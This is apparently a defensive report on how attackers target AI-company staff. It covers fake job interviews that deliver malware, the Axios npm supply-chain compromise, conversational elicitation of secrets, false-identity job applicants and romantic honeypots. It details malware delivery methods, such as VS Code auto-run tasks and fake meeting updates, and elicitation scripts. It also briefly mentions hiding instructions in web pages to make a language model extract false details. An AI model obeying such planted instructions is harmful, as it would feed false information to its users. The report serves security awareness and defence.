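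Attempts to confuse the profiling software have been less successful. The 2024 extraction study proposed hiding instructions in a personal page so that a language model would extract false details. Chen and colleagues tried this against their own program, and it worked at most 0.23% of the time. Instructing the models to refuse privacy-related tasks also failed almost completely. Going to the original publishers worked better. Chen and colleagues' audits gave some volunteers enough evidence to get pages and copies taken down, though their study does not give a success rate.

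### What companies can change, and what it costs

A researcher loses almost nothing by using a separate public email address for papers and code. She keeps her name on the work and collaborators can still reach her, while messages from strangers go through the company's filter.

An attacker learns much less from "Engineer" on LinkedIn than from "maintains the release-signing service", and Casoria and Romano list several criminal and state-backed groups that searched for people by role. But a vague profile also hides an employee from rival recruiters. If an employer requires vague profiles, staff may reasonably suspect that this is why. A company that wants them to follow the rule should probably limit it to the few roles with unusual access.

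Replacing names with a team credit has the greatest drawbacks. Researchers build careers on named publications, and foreign researchers can use authorship as evidence when they apply for an American visa for people of extraordinary ability. A company that credits only "the team" may lose candidates to one that credits people. Named authorship also lets outsiders question someone about a safety claim and check whether a supposed employee exists. An alphabetical list without task labels keeps most of these benefits while concealing who runs the training cluster.

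Company-branded clothing can reveal where someone works, but it is easy to give up. After a threat in November 2025, OpenAI told employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with its logo, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Plain clothes make employees harder to identify in a nearby café, though someone watching the office entrance could still identify them.

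## How do fake job interviews and coding tests infect engineers' computers?

A fake interview gives an engineer a believable reason to run an attacker's code on her own computer. The attacker uses her LinkedIn page to decide which job to offer. The code may arrive as a take-home test, a project to review or a "fix" for a broken video call. Because she runs it herself, the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in her computer.

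The best-documented operation of this kind is Contagious Interview, a North Korean campaign that has run since at least 2022. In September 2026, agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany published a joint advisory about the group behind it, which they call WaterPlum. The group infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries and took funds or credentials from over 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (The Hacker News, 2026). *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that these infections took place between December 2025 and July 2026 and that the hackers pose as AI or blockchain companies.

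The campaign mainly targets web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists, not AI researchers. The thefts average only about $360 per infected device, and even if every stolen wallet came from a different device, about three-quarters of the devices yielded none. Many of those devices may still have held logins to an employer's systems, so the campaign also matters to companies that own no cryptocurrency.

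### From the first message to the employer's code

Hackers usually first contact engineers on LinkedIn, a freelance site or a chat forum. Sophos' *NICKEL ALLEY strategy* describes an invented software company, Astra Byte Sync, for which the hackers made a website, a LinkedIn page and a GitHub account. They carelessly left template text in the website's title and linked the LinkedIn page to the site of a real aerospace company.

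In May 2026 the hackers targeted the community Slack of Elastic, a software company with its own security researchers. According to Elastic Security Labs, a user named Maxwell posted in the jobs channel seeking an experienced developer to help upgrade an online shop, then continued in private messages with anyone interested.

The interviews that follow can closely resemble real ones. Microsoft found that they often include technical discussions, assignments and follow-up messages. A reporter for Indicator got inside one operation and found that the hackers had recruited freelancers who did not know whom they were working for. Freelancers who sincerely believe in the company are probably more convincing than the hackers would be.

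Then the candidate receives a test. Maxwell's test was a working online shop, copied from a public template. The hackers had hidden pieces of malware inside its pictures of national flags, and the program reassembled them every time the shop's server started. The shop otherwise ran normally. When Elastic Security Labs published its findings, no antivirus product flagged any of the infected projects it had collected.

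In other cases the test seems to break. Sophos found interview websites that displayed an error and told the candidate to run a command on her computer to fix it. The command downloaded malware from an address that, when opened in a browser, showed only a notice that the assessment link might have expired. The notice was probably a decoy, and it could have reassured a careful candidate who checked the address before running the command.

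Sometimes a candidate can infect her computer just by opening the project folder. Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing code, lets a project include tasks that start automatically when someone opens its folder. Programmers use this for routine chores, but the hackers use it to download malware. A prompt first asks whether the user trusts the project's author. If she clicks yes, the task runs, even if she hasn't run the project or read any of its code. The prompt is easy to approve without thinking because it also appears for legitimate projects. An engineer who has already marked the parent folder as trusted may not see it.

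Once running, the malware copies saved browser passwords, cloud credentials, signing keys, password-manager files and source code. The version in Maxwell's test also checked the clipboard twice a second and let the hackers run commands remotely. Sophos found malware that also took browser cookies, which can contain session tokens.

The hackers reach an employer most easily if the candidate does the test on her work laptop, and Sophos reports that they persistently ask candidates to run the code on corporate machines. Sophos concludes that the group also wants to spy on companies or tamper with their software, though its main goal still appears to be cryptocurrency. A personal computer can also give the hackers access to the employer if its owner has ever saved a work password or access key on it. GitHub's *Security alert* (2023) had already described a campaign that used invitations to shared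 code to target technology workers' personal accounts.

### The Axios compromise of March 2026

The false "fix" also reached OpenAI's software in March 2026, after attackers deceived someone outside the company, Jason Saayman. He is the lead maintainer of Axios, a free library that programs use to send and fetch data over the web. Developers download it about 100 million times a week. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that mostly steals cryptocurrency and that researchers track separately from Contagious Interview. The attackers used a business contact as their pretext instead of a job, but their method was otherwise very similar.

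About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. In his post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, Saayman wrote that the attackers had cloned the founder's likeness and the company. They invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. It ran on the real Slack service, so its address would have looked legitimate. Apparent employees shared LinkedIn posts there, and the members seemed to include other maintainers of free software.

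The attackers then scheduled a video meeting on Microsoft Teams. *Axios Hack*, an AI-written summary of a video commentary, says they set it a week ahead and later postponed it by another week. The summary is weak evidence, but it fits Saayman's two-week timeline. A delay would also have made the attackers seem less pushy.

Several people appeared to be on the call. Saayman saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan. Willison (2026), in *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, considers the trick very effective. Willison himself often has to install meeting software at the last moment, and clicks yes to everything to avoid being late.

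The trojan gave the attackers Saayman's login for npm, the public registry from which JavaScript projects download libraries. Trend Micro found that the attackers changed the email address on his account to one they controlled. They published an infected version of Axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second about 40 minutes later. Users soon posted warnings, but the attackers used Saayman's GitHub account to delete them. Datadog Security Labs reported that another maintainer raised the alarm at 01:38 but could not lock the attackers out because the stolen account had higher permissions. npm removed both versions by 03:15.

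The Axios supply chain hack did damage in less than three hours. The security company Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

#### What happened at OpenAI

An automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and Atlas, downloaded and ran the infected version. The process had access to the signing certificate, which the attackers could have used to make their own malware look like an OpenAI app.

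OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps of the process ran. It still treated the certificate as stolen, so it issued a new one, rebuilt its Mac apps and worked with Apple to block new software signed with the old one. Mac users had to update by 8 May. OpenAI checked its past approvals and found no unexpected software, and no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its products.

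OpenAI traced the problem to a mistake in its settings. The process identified one component by a label that can later point to different code, instead of by a fixed version. It also accepted new packages immediately. A one-day wait would have kept the infected Axios out, since npm removed it within hours.

OpenAI had started to introduce such waits but had not finished when attackers compromised another library, TanStack, in May. The malware reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. It took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also held signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace its certificates again.

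#### Where someone could have stopped it

| Step in the Axios attack | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| The "founder" writes to Saayman | Contact the founder through the company's own website |
| The Slack workspace lists familiar maintainers | Ask one of them, outside Slack, whether he joined it |
| The call demands an update | Refuse, and update Teams only from Microsoft's site |
| The npm account gets a new email address | Alert the other maintainers and delay the next release |
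| The attackers publish with Saayman's npm login | Accept only releases that come through the project's usual GitHub process |
| The attackers delete users' warnings | Give a second maintainer the power to lock the account |
| OpenAI's signing process fetches the new version | Use fixed versions and wait before accepting new ones |

Refusing the update has worked for other people. The Hacker News reports that the campaign targeted several other maintainers of widely used JavaScript software. Pelle Wessman joined what he thought was a podcast recording and refused to install an app. The attackers then asked him to run a command, and when he refused that too, they erased their messages and disappeared. Jean Burellier declined an update and suggested another time for the call, and the attackers removed him from their Slack workspaces. A genuine contact would normally agree to another time, so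 suggesting one is an easy test. These people noticed something and later spoke about it, but others may have installed the update without realising.

After the attack, Saayman reset his devices and credentials and adopted a system that ties each release to the project's automated process. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, argues that neither this system nor two-factor sign-in matters once an attacker controls the maintainer's computer. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by another JavaScript maintainer, explains that the system checks who published a release but not whether that person meant to. This objection is strong when one person can publish alone, but if a second maintainer had to approve every release from a different computer, the attackers would have needed to deceive both.

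### Why the usual advice fails engineers

Telling engineers not to run code from strangers won't work, because their jobs require it. A researcher testing a new method may download the code published with it and run it the same day, along with dozens of libraries written by people she doesn't know. A coding test looks like the same activity, and employers commonly use such tests. Microsoft notes that candidates are also eager and short of time.

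The secrecy of a job search makes these attacks harder to catch. An engineer who gets a strange email at work can show it to the security team, but if the message is a coding test that appears to come from a rival company, asking for help means telling her employer that she might leave. She will probably do the test alone in the evening. If something goes wrong, she has a reason to keep quiet while the thieves use her logins, unless her employer has credibly promised not to hold the job search against her.

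AI staff are also used to unexpected job offers, many of them genuine and some very generous, so a surprisingly high salary is not a reliable sign of a fake offer in this field.

### How to take a coding test safely

The candidate should first check the recruiter through the company's website, which she should find herself instead of following a link. She can write to the address on its careers page and ask whether the recruiter works there. This exposes someone who falsely claims to work for a real company. It doesn't expose an invented company like Astra Byte Sync, because whoever invented it can also use its website to confirm the vacancy. For an unfamiliar company, she needs evidence that the recruiter could not have recently fabricated, such as confirmation from a former employee she knows. Sophos found that the hackers had registered one malicious web address on the same day they used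 it.

A familiar sender or face is weak evidence that a contact is genuine. North Korean hackers take over a real person's Telegram account and invite that person's contacts to a video call on which the sound never works, according to a Fortune (2026) reporter they had targeted. In another case, The Record reported that a victim told investigators about seeing an apparent deepfake of a chief executive on the call. The Open Source Security Foundation advises confirming unusual requests through a separate, already known channel, according to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*.

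Microsoft recommends doing coding tests in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the candidate deletes afterwards. Malware inside it can steal little, provided she has not signed in to her usual accounts there or connected it to her own files and clipboard. The malware that Elastic Security Labs examined recognises virtual machines, but it only labels them for the hackers and keeps running. A virtual machine won't protect her if she installs a "fix" for the video call on her real computer.

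She should refuse to trust the project in her editor and switch off automatic tasks so that she can read the files without starting anything. This protects her only until she runs the project, which most tests require. A quick read would also probably not have revealed the malware hidden in pictures of flags. She should therefore use a virtual machine as well as these settings.

Nobody should take an interview or a coding test on a work device. A genuine company has no good reason to want its test run on another employer's laptop, so a recruiter's insistence on using one is a sign of fraud. But personal computers usually lack the monitoring that might detect the malware, so this rule works best if work accounts and keys are never on them. Microsoft also advises companies to use credentials that expire quickly, which leaves a thief less time to use them.

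To make safe habits easier, an employer could give every engineer a ready-made disposable machine for any unfamiliar code, including code from research papers, so that using one doesn't reveal a job search. AI companies should also review their own hiring, since the hackers pose as AI companies. If a company runs its tests entirely in a browser and states this on its careers page, a candidate has a clear reason to refuse when someone claiming to represent the company asks them to download a folder.

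### Applicants under false identities

North Korea also does the reverse, having IT workers apply for remote jobs under false names. In 2026 New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and other countries warned employers about these workers in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on North Korean IT Workers*, and Anthropic warns investors about applicants with false identities in its securities filing. According to the September advisory, some members of WaterPlum do this work too. Helpers in the employer's country keep the company laptops at home and let the workers control them from abroad. A successful applicant gets a real employee account and access to source code, as The Hacker News points out, so he doesn't need to deceive an engineer. The FBI advises interviewers to ask for specific details about the places where applicants say they live or studied, and to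 complete as much of the hiring as possible in person. Meeting in person is the harder test to pass, because an applicant can rehearse facts about a city but can't easily send someone else to the office every time, though it is also the test that a company hiring across several continents will be most tempted to skip.

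## How are technical secrets drawn out in conversation?

Skilled questioners usually say something that makes the other person want to share a secret, rather than asking for it. Such a conversation leaves no file for investigators to examine, unlike a fake coding test.

### The standard techniques

DCSA's *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the US agency that oversees security at defence contractors, describes ten techniques, five of which matter most for technical staff.

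Flattery works because people like to feel that their work is appreciated. It even works on modest people, since an engineer who responds to a stranger's praise by crediting a colleague reveals who built the system.

Someone seeking a technical secret can make a deliberate error so that the listener corrects it. The FBI (2015) gives an example in which someone dismisses a process as a dream project that will never get off the ground. Correcting mistakes is part of a researcher's job, and it feels less like disclosing a secret than answering a question does. Criticizing a person's company works similarly, since people who care about their work will defend it with details.

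Trading confidences means offering a secret first ("I shouldn't tell you this, but...") so that the other person feels obliged to share one in return. The secret offered can be worthless or invented.

An elicitor may feign ignorance so that the target will explain a subject to them. DCSA notes that elicitors often use this tactic on academics, who are used to explaining things and do so readily.

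Bracketing means asking about a range instead of a number. People who would never state a figure will often say "a bit higher than that". If the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, each honest "higher" or "lower" can halve the range, so five answers can narrow it to about three percentage points (100 ÷ 2^5 ≈ 3.1). Those answers can come from five different colleagues, none of whom has revealed much.

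### A conversation at a party

Dov Harker, a fictional engineer who trains language models, is at a conference party. A woman introduces herself as Marta, from a start-up he hasn't heard of, and says his talk was the only one she took notes on. She says she is new to training data and finds it bewildering. "At least I can ignore synthetic text," she says, meaning text written by other AI models. "Everyone knows it ruins a model." Dov says it does so only if you add it too early. Marta lowers her voice and says she shouldn't tell him this, but her team got to 5% synthetic text before it ruined their model. "Five? You can go much higher." She asks whether he means 20% or 30%. "High thirties, near the end of the run," says Dov. "We lost two months finding out that the timing matters more than the amount."

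Marta now knows roughly how much synthetic text Dov's company adds and when, and which mistake to avoid. Dov would have refused to tell her any of this if she had asked directly. He goes home thinking he told her only that synthetic text can be useful, which anyone could have read in a paper.

In a safer version of this conversation, he is just as friendly but tells Marta nothing. When she praises the talk, he thanks her and asks which part she plans to use. When she says training data bewilders her, he recommends a published survey. When she says that synthetic text ruins models, he doesn't correct her, and says, "Plenty of people would agree with you." He sympathises about her team's failed model without mentioning a failure of his own. When she asks whether the figure is 20% or 30%, he says, "I don't discuss numbers from work, not even wrong ones. What did you do before the start-up?"

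Most of these replies follow DCSA's advice, which includes changing the subject, pointing to public websites, giving a vague answer, and asking "Why do you ask?" The leaflet also suggests casually asking to take a photo with the stranger.

Dov's rule about numbers works only if he applies it every time. If he laughs at 5% and declines to comment on 35%, Marta can infer the answer from his silence. Leaving an error uncorrected is probably the hardest of these habits for a researcher, because it can feel dishonest or make him look ignorant.

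Most people who ask such questions at a conference are just curious, and Dov can't tell whether Marta is one of them. He doesn't need to, because the same replies work for a spy, a competitor or a sincere beginner. If she keeps returning to the numbers after he has changed the subject, he should tell the security team.

### Is it more effective than asking directly?

The guidance comes from counterintelligence experience, but psychologists have tested a related method in the laboratory. This method, the Scharff technique, is named after Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War who chatted amiably with prisoners and appeared to know everything already. *Eliciting human intelligence*, a thesis on the technique, describes an experiment in which 60 participants learned about a fictional terrorist attack and then played semi-cooperative informants on the telephone. Interviewers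 who used the technique got more new information than those who asked direct questions. Their informants also underestimated how much they had revealed, while informants who faced direct questions overestimated it.

Studies by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, consistently find that people who want to hold something back try to work out what the questioner already knows and wants to learn. A friendly, well-informed questioner makes both harder to judge. But deliberate errors by the questioner may be less useful than the official lists imply. In a related experiment with 119 participants, interviewers who made only correct claims obtained more new information than those who mixed in incorrect ones.

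These effects may differ in size outside the experiment, because playing an informant is different from protecting an employer's secrets at a party. But if engineers also underestimate how much they have revealed, a company that asks them to report disclosures will miss many. The company should ask them what the stranger wanted to know, which is easier to remember accurately.

### Why AI researchers are exposed

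AI research developed around published papers and shared code, and researchers earn respect by explaining things well. A researcher who answers every question vaguely may seem rude or incompetent. Many researchers have friends at rival companies, such as former classmates, co-authors and flatmates, and swap news with them as people in any profession do. These friends don't need a false identity to learn a secret and may mean no harm, but the secret still reaches a competitor.

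Conferences make elicitation easier. DCSA warns that elicitors prefer to meet their targets away from work, where the targets relax and may be drinking. At an AI company's recruiting party, it is normal to ask a stranger what he works on and whether he is happy in his job. DCSA's *BTAC Bulletin* (2025) adds that reorganisations and staff changes can create more opportunities for elicitation, partly because they leave people with grievances. For example, an engineer who complains to a competitor that his team has lost half its chips to another project reveals information about both projects.

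Staff often don't know exactly what is secret. A company may have published a method but not the settings that make it work, or a rumour online may already be half right. People also tend to forget that knowing which ideas failed can save a competitor months. Staff would soon learn to ignore a rule that everything is confidential, because they would have to break it to have any normal conversation with their peers.

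A short written list works better because an engineer can remember it at a party. It might look like this:

| Do not discuss outside the company | Free to discuss |
|---|---|
| Unpublished methods, including those that failed | Anything in the company's papers and public posts |
| Any number from a training run, even to deny a wrong one | Published figures from any company |
| Whether a rumour about the company's models is true | That the rumour exists |
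| Release dates, computing capacity and shortages | Products already on sale |
| Who works on which unannounced project | Your own job title and published work |

The right-hand column gives people something to talk about. The list should name kinds of information, not the secrets themselves, because a list of secrets would be worth stealing. It also needs an owner who answers questions quickly and moves items to the right-hand column when the company publishes them. No one appears to have tested such a list against elicitation, but DCSA advises people to know in advance what they cannot share, and the list makes that much easier.

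### Paid consultants, headhunters and journalists

Some elicitors give a professional reason for the conversation and often offer a fee. In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned members of parliament that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn profiles to approach people "at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025). They worked through headhunters, consultants and cover companies. NDTV's *MI5 warns UK lawmakers of Chinese spies posing as headhunters on LinkedIn* reports that they offered targets job interviews and commissioned reports from them. MI5 told lawmakers and their staff to be wary of expenses-paid trips to China and consultancy fees in cryptocurrency. It also said thousands of suspicious job adverts had appeared online, according to Arab News' *Britain's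 MI5 spy service warns lawmakers of Chinese spy risk* (2025).

OpenAI has seen parts of two similar operations because the people behind them used ChatGPT to write or translate their messages. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a group, probably operating from China, that claimed to represent Visionary Advisory Group, a consultancy supposedly based in Turkey. The group translated an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic and financial policy, and offers to buy classified documents. Several of its social media accounts posed as journalists at an outlet called Focus Lens News, which the group itself described as a cover for gathering intelligence.

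The operation was small, with nine accounts on X and one website. The website's English contact menu contained Chinese characters. OpenAI could not confirm that the group had sent the offers or obtained any information. A large following is poor evidence that a journalist is real. The outlet's X account had 17,000 followers, but it had posted nothing for almost a decade before mid-2024, which suggests that someone had taken over an old account.

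OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another probable Chinese group, which drafted emails from "Nimbus Hub Consulting" to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. It asked ChatGPT to cite each recipient's career as proof that they were an exact fit. In the emails, the group promised easy, confidential work and bonuses, said little about the work and tried to move the recipient to a video call. A genuine offer usually includes a verifiable job title, a reasonable pay range and a link to a real vacancy. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied.

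These groups wanted political and economic information, but the same pretext would work well on an AI company's staff. It closely resembles the business of expert networks, which arrange paid calls between investors and people who know an industry first-hand. The engineer on such a call may not know who the client is, and a high fee, like a high salary, proves little in the AI industry. A simple rule is to refuse paid calls about one's own field unless the employer has approved them.

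Rules about dealing with journalists are harder to write because seeking information that a company would rather keep private is part of a journalist's job. Journalists also often prefer encrypted apps, although security training commonly treats a request to switch to one as a warning sign. Some employees have good reasons to speak to the press about safety. To protect themselves and the company from impostors, they should call the newsroom on a number they found themselves before saying anything, and look for articles that the reporter published long before contacting them.

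### Does training help people resist?

Most field experiments have tested whether people do what a stranger asks, not whether they unintentionally reveal a secret. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, sent 31 people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their keys. Of the employees who had received information about social engineering, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. Visitors who claimed authority were no more likely to get the keys than those who didn't.

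The effect of training may fade quickly. In Bullée, Montoya and colleagues' *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, students telephoned 48 researchers at a Dutch university, told them that their computers were sending spam and asked them to install a program. Some had earlier received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder. Of those without this training, 12 of 26 (46%) installed the program, compared with 1 of 11 called a week after the training and 6 of 11 called after two weeks. These groups are tiny, and the experimenters counted anyone who couldn't remember the materials as untrained, which may have made the training look better than it was.

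People are bad at predicting how they will behave. In a survey of Dutch academic researchers reported in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, nobody expected to install software for an unknown caller, and only 3% expected to give a stranger their office key. An engineer who is sure he would see through Marta may be equally wrong.

A brief warning can fail to stop people from disclosing information. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, asked visitors to a Dutch shopping district for personal details. Before asking, they questioned some people about online dangers and warned others not to disclose such information. Overall, 79.1% gave their email address and 43.5% gave nine digits of their bank account number. Neither measure reduced disclosure, and the warning may have increased it. Bullée and Junger (2020),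 in *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, combined 19 studies, including some on phishing, and found that intensive training with a narrow focus worked better than light or broad training.

In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies* (2020), Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues told half of 120 mock informants to consider what the interviewer already knew and reveal only that. The briefing led those who faced the Scharff technique to try more defensive tactics, but it didn't help informants stick to known facts. Briefed informants revealed an average of 1.62 facts the interviewer already knew, compared with 1.65 for unbriefed informants.

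Practice looks more promising. Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff (2024), in *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, tested 72 volunteers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. In an earlier experiment, MITRE had sent 300 employees of another company increasingly blatant LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, and only 35% reported them. In the new trial, everyone read slides about elicitation, and half then received practice messages and feedback for five weeks. Over the next 12 months, without knowing that the test was still running, the group that had practised reported 54.7% of the malicious messages, and the other group reported 31.0%.

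The group that had practised also reported more harmless messages, 20.0% against 8.3%, so some of the gain came from being more willing to report anything. The usual measure of how well people tell two things apart is *d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* converts each rate into a distance on the normal curve. Calculated from the group averages, *d*′ is 0.96 with practice and 0.89 without, almost no difference. Caputo and colleagues give 1.39 and 1.02, but they first multiplied each rate by the share of all messages that were of that type, which distorts the comparison. Extra reports are still useful to a security team that can handle the false alarms. But few people in either group replied to the malicious messages, so we can't tell from the trial whether practice prevents leaks.

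All the test messages were emails or texts, which give people time to think. An AI company could add spoken practice, in which a colleague plays a stranger at a party, tries to get an invented figure out of an engineer, and then tells the engineer what he gave away. The feedback is probably the most valuable part, because people who have just been skilfully questioned tend to think they said very little.

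## How do romantic and sexual approaches work, and how common are they?

In a honeypot, an attacker uses romance or sex to gain either the trust people give a partner or material for blackmail. A stranger at a party has perhaps an hour to elicit information, while a partner can ask about work every evening without seeming odd. There is no reliable count of how often either kind of honeypot targets AI staff.

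### The two forms

In the long form, the attacker first builds what feels like an ordinary relationship. Requests start small, perhaps an introduction to a colleague or a look at some slides, and the target may never learn that the attacker is working for someone else. Sometimes the attacker eventually admits it and recruits the target to help knowingly.

East Germany's foreign intelligence service used romantic and sexual approaches so often that its male agents became known as Romeo spies. Grey Dynamics' *Honeypot* quotes the service's chief, Markus Wolf, as writing that sex "opens up channels of communications more quickly than other approaches". In 1968 one such agent began a relationship with Gabriele Gast, a West German doctoral student visiting East Germany for her research. She had no secrets to pass on at the time, but five years later she joined West Germany's foreign intelligence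 service and gave its secrets to the East until her arrest in 1990.

A sexual approach meant for blackmail may need only one night. In 1954 Soviet intelligence arranged a party in Moscow for John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy, and photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. Soviet intelligence used the photographs to blackmail him into spying, and he passed on naval secrets until his arrest in 1962.

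Blackmail is easier for an employee to notice than a long relationship, which may contain no clearly suspicious moment for years. The blackmailer has to make the threat explicit, though shame often stops people from reporting it.

A few honeypots are meant to lure the target to a place where he or she can be captured. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, was giving a London newspaper details of Israel's weapons programme when he went to Rome with a woman he had met in London. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, whose agents kidnapped him there.

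### The Nvidia affair

In 2017, the security firm SecureWorks reported that hackers it linked to Iran had used a fake persona, a young photographer named "Mia Ash", to target employees of organizations in the Middle East. The persona contacted one employee on LinkedIn, moved the conversation to Facebook, and exchanged messages with him for several weeks. It then sent him a "photography survey" containing malware and encouraged him to open it at work.

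#### What Jensen Huang has admitted

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 at a dinner for new cloud customers, according to ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he was not ‘in love’ with Alice Huang* (2026) reports that their sexual relationship began in the second half of 2024 and ended early in 2026. For much of that time she was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips.

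He had not told his company about the sexual relationship. On his lawyers' advice, he had also left it off a government form connected with his security clearance. He denies giving her any confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He also says that he does not believe she was a spy and that he first learned of the suspicion from the media.

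Jensen Huang's account is not yet settled. Wang (2026), in *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*, reports that a House committee found apparent contradictions between Huang's closed-door testimony and that of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter.

#### What others have said

American officials reportedly believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). These claims come from press accounts of intelligence that the government has not published, and they do not specify what information she allegedly passed. China calls the allegations "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as CEO of Nvidia*.

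MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said input from senior American officials had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

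The evidence for that confidence is weaker than it seems. The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the officials had not formally investigated Huang. They relied on inquiries into two Nvidia customers suspected of smuggling chips. Those inquiries found no evidence that he had knowingly passed sensitive technology to China, but smuggling inquiries are poorly suited to finding out what someone said in private.

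#### What nobody has established

Nobody has publicly established whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, began the relationship for that purpose or obtained any secrets. Reuters could neither reach her nor confirm any link to Chinese spy services. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a spy (Reuters, 2026, *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*). Singapore also investigated her, over server purchases, not espionage. It found insufficient evidence of offences related to the purchases, but barred her from returning because she had given police inaccurate information (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*).

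On 6 December, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Alice Huang had acted as an undeclared foreign agent. That inquiry is separate from the one into chip exports. Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026) names two laws she may have broken, one on registering as an agent of foreign interests and one on acting for a foreign government. Neither requires proof that anyone stole a secret. Blanche said prosecutors had no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia. No charges against Alice Huang have been reported.

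#### Favours and introductions

The undisputed facts still matter to a security team because they include favours and introductions. When Singapore detained Alice Huang in the late summer of 2025, she called Jensen Huang for help. He discussed it with Teter, who called the US Commerce Department to ask about her detention. After she left Megaspeed, she told a team of Nvidia executives about her plans and suggested that the company strengthen its position in China. Jensen Huang said she was interested in a job there.

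A large customer might have received the same help without an affair. But Nvidia could not judge whether the help was appropriate, because the people giving it did not know about the relationship. A rule that staff must disclose a relationship with any customer, supplier or competitor would have covered this relationship without anyone having to decide whether she was a spy.

### The "sex warfare" claims of 2025

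In October 2025 The Times of London reported that China and Russia were using seduction to steal technology from Silicon Valley. Its most quoted source was James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, a firm that advises American companies on risks in China. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, some agents allegedly married their targets and had children with them.

Mulvenon said he had been receiving many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from "the same type of attractive young Chinese woman", according to Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows*. He also said security had turned away two women who tried to enter an investment-risk conference in Virginia with detailed knowledge of the participants. Neither story includes a relationship or a stolen secret, or shows who sent the women. Ordinary fraudsters also use attractive profile pictures, and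 anyone can learn a lot about a conference from its website.

Mulvenon has studied espionage for three decades and may know of cases he cannot discuss. He also works in a business that benefits when companies worry about China. The Times interviewed five intelligence experts, who made a more modest claim than the headline phrase "sex warfare" suggests. They described seduction as only one of several methods, alongside approaches by supposed investors and academics.

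Other accounts are weaker. Euromaidan Press' *Former spy reveals how Chinese, Russian agents seduce Silicon Valley specialists* relies on Alia Roza, who told the New York Post that she used to be a Russian spy. George Khoury had earlier relayed a similar story on the legal website FindLaw, citing a Mercury News report that Russian intelligence used sex workers at an expensive Silicon Valley hotel.

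The main public response to the 2025 claims seems to have been mockery, and TechSpot describes memes spreading soon after publication. No one appears to have published a detailed rebuttal, which would be difficult because outsiders can check so little of what was claimed. The claims make it plausible that honeypots occur in Silicon Valley, but they can't show how often.

Honeypots would be hard to count even with better reporting, because targets can overlook or hide them at least as easily as any other successful attack. Even in the Nvidia case, which involved the FBI and two congressional committees, the public still doesn't know whether it counts as a honeypot.

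### Warning signs and false alarms

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The article lists four of his warning signs, all common in innocent relationships.

| Warning sign | Why it is common in innocent relationships |
|---|---|
| The relationship moves unusually fast | Many people fall in love quickly, or meet when one of them is about to move away |
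| Persistent questions about sensitive work | Partners ask about each other's day, and many people in San Francisco work in the same industry |
| Requests to meet influential colleagues | Couples meet each other's friends, and people looking for jobs or investors want introductions |
| Encouragement to keep secrets | Someone may be hiding a divorce, a workplace romance or their sexuality from family |

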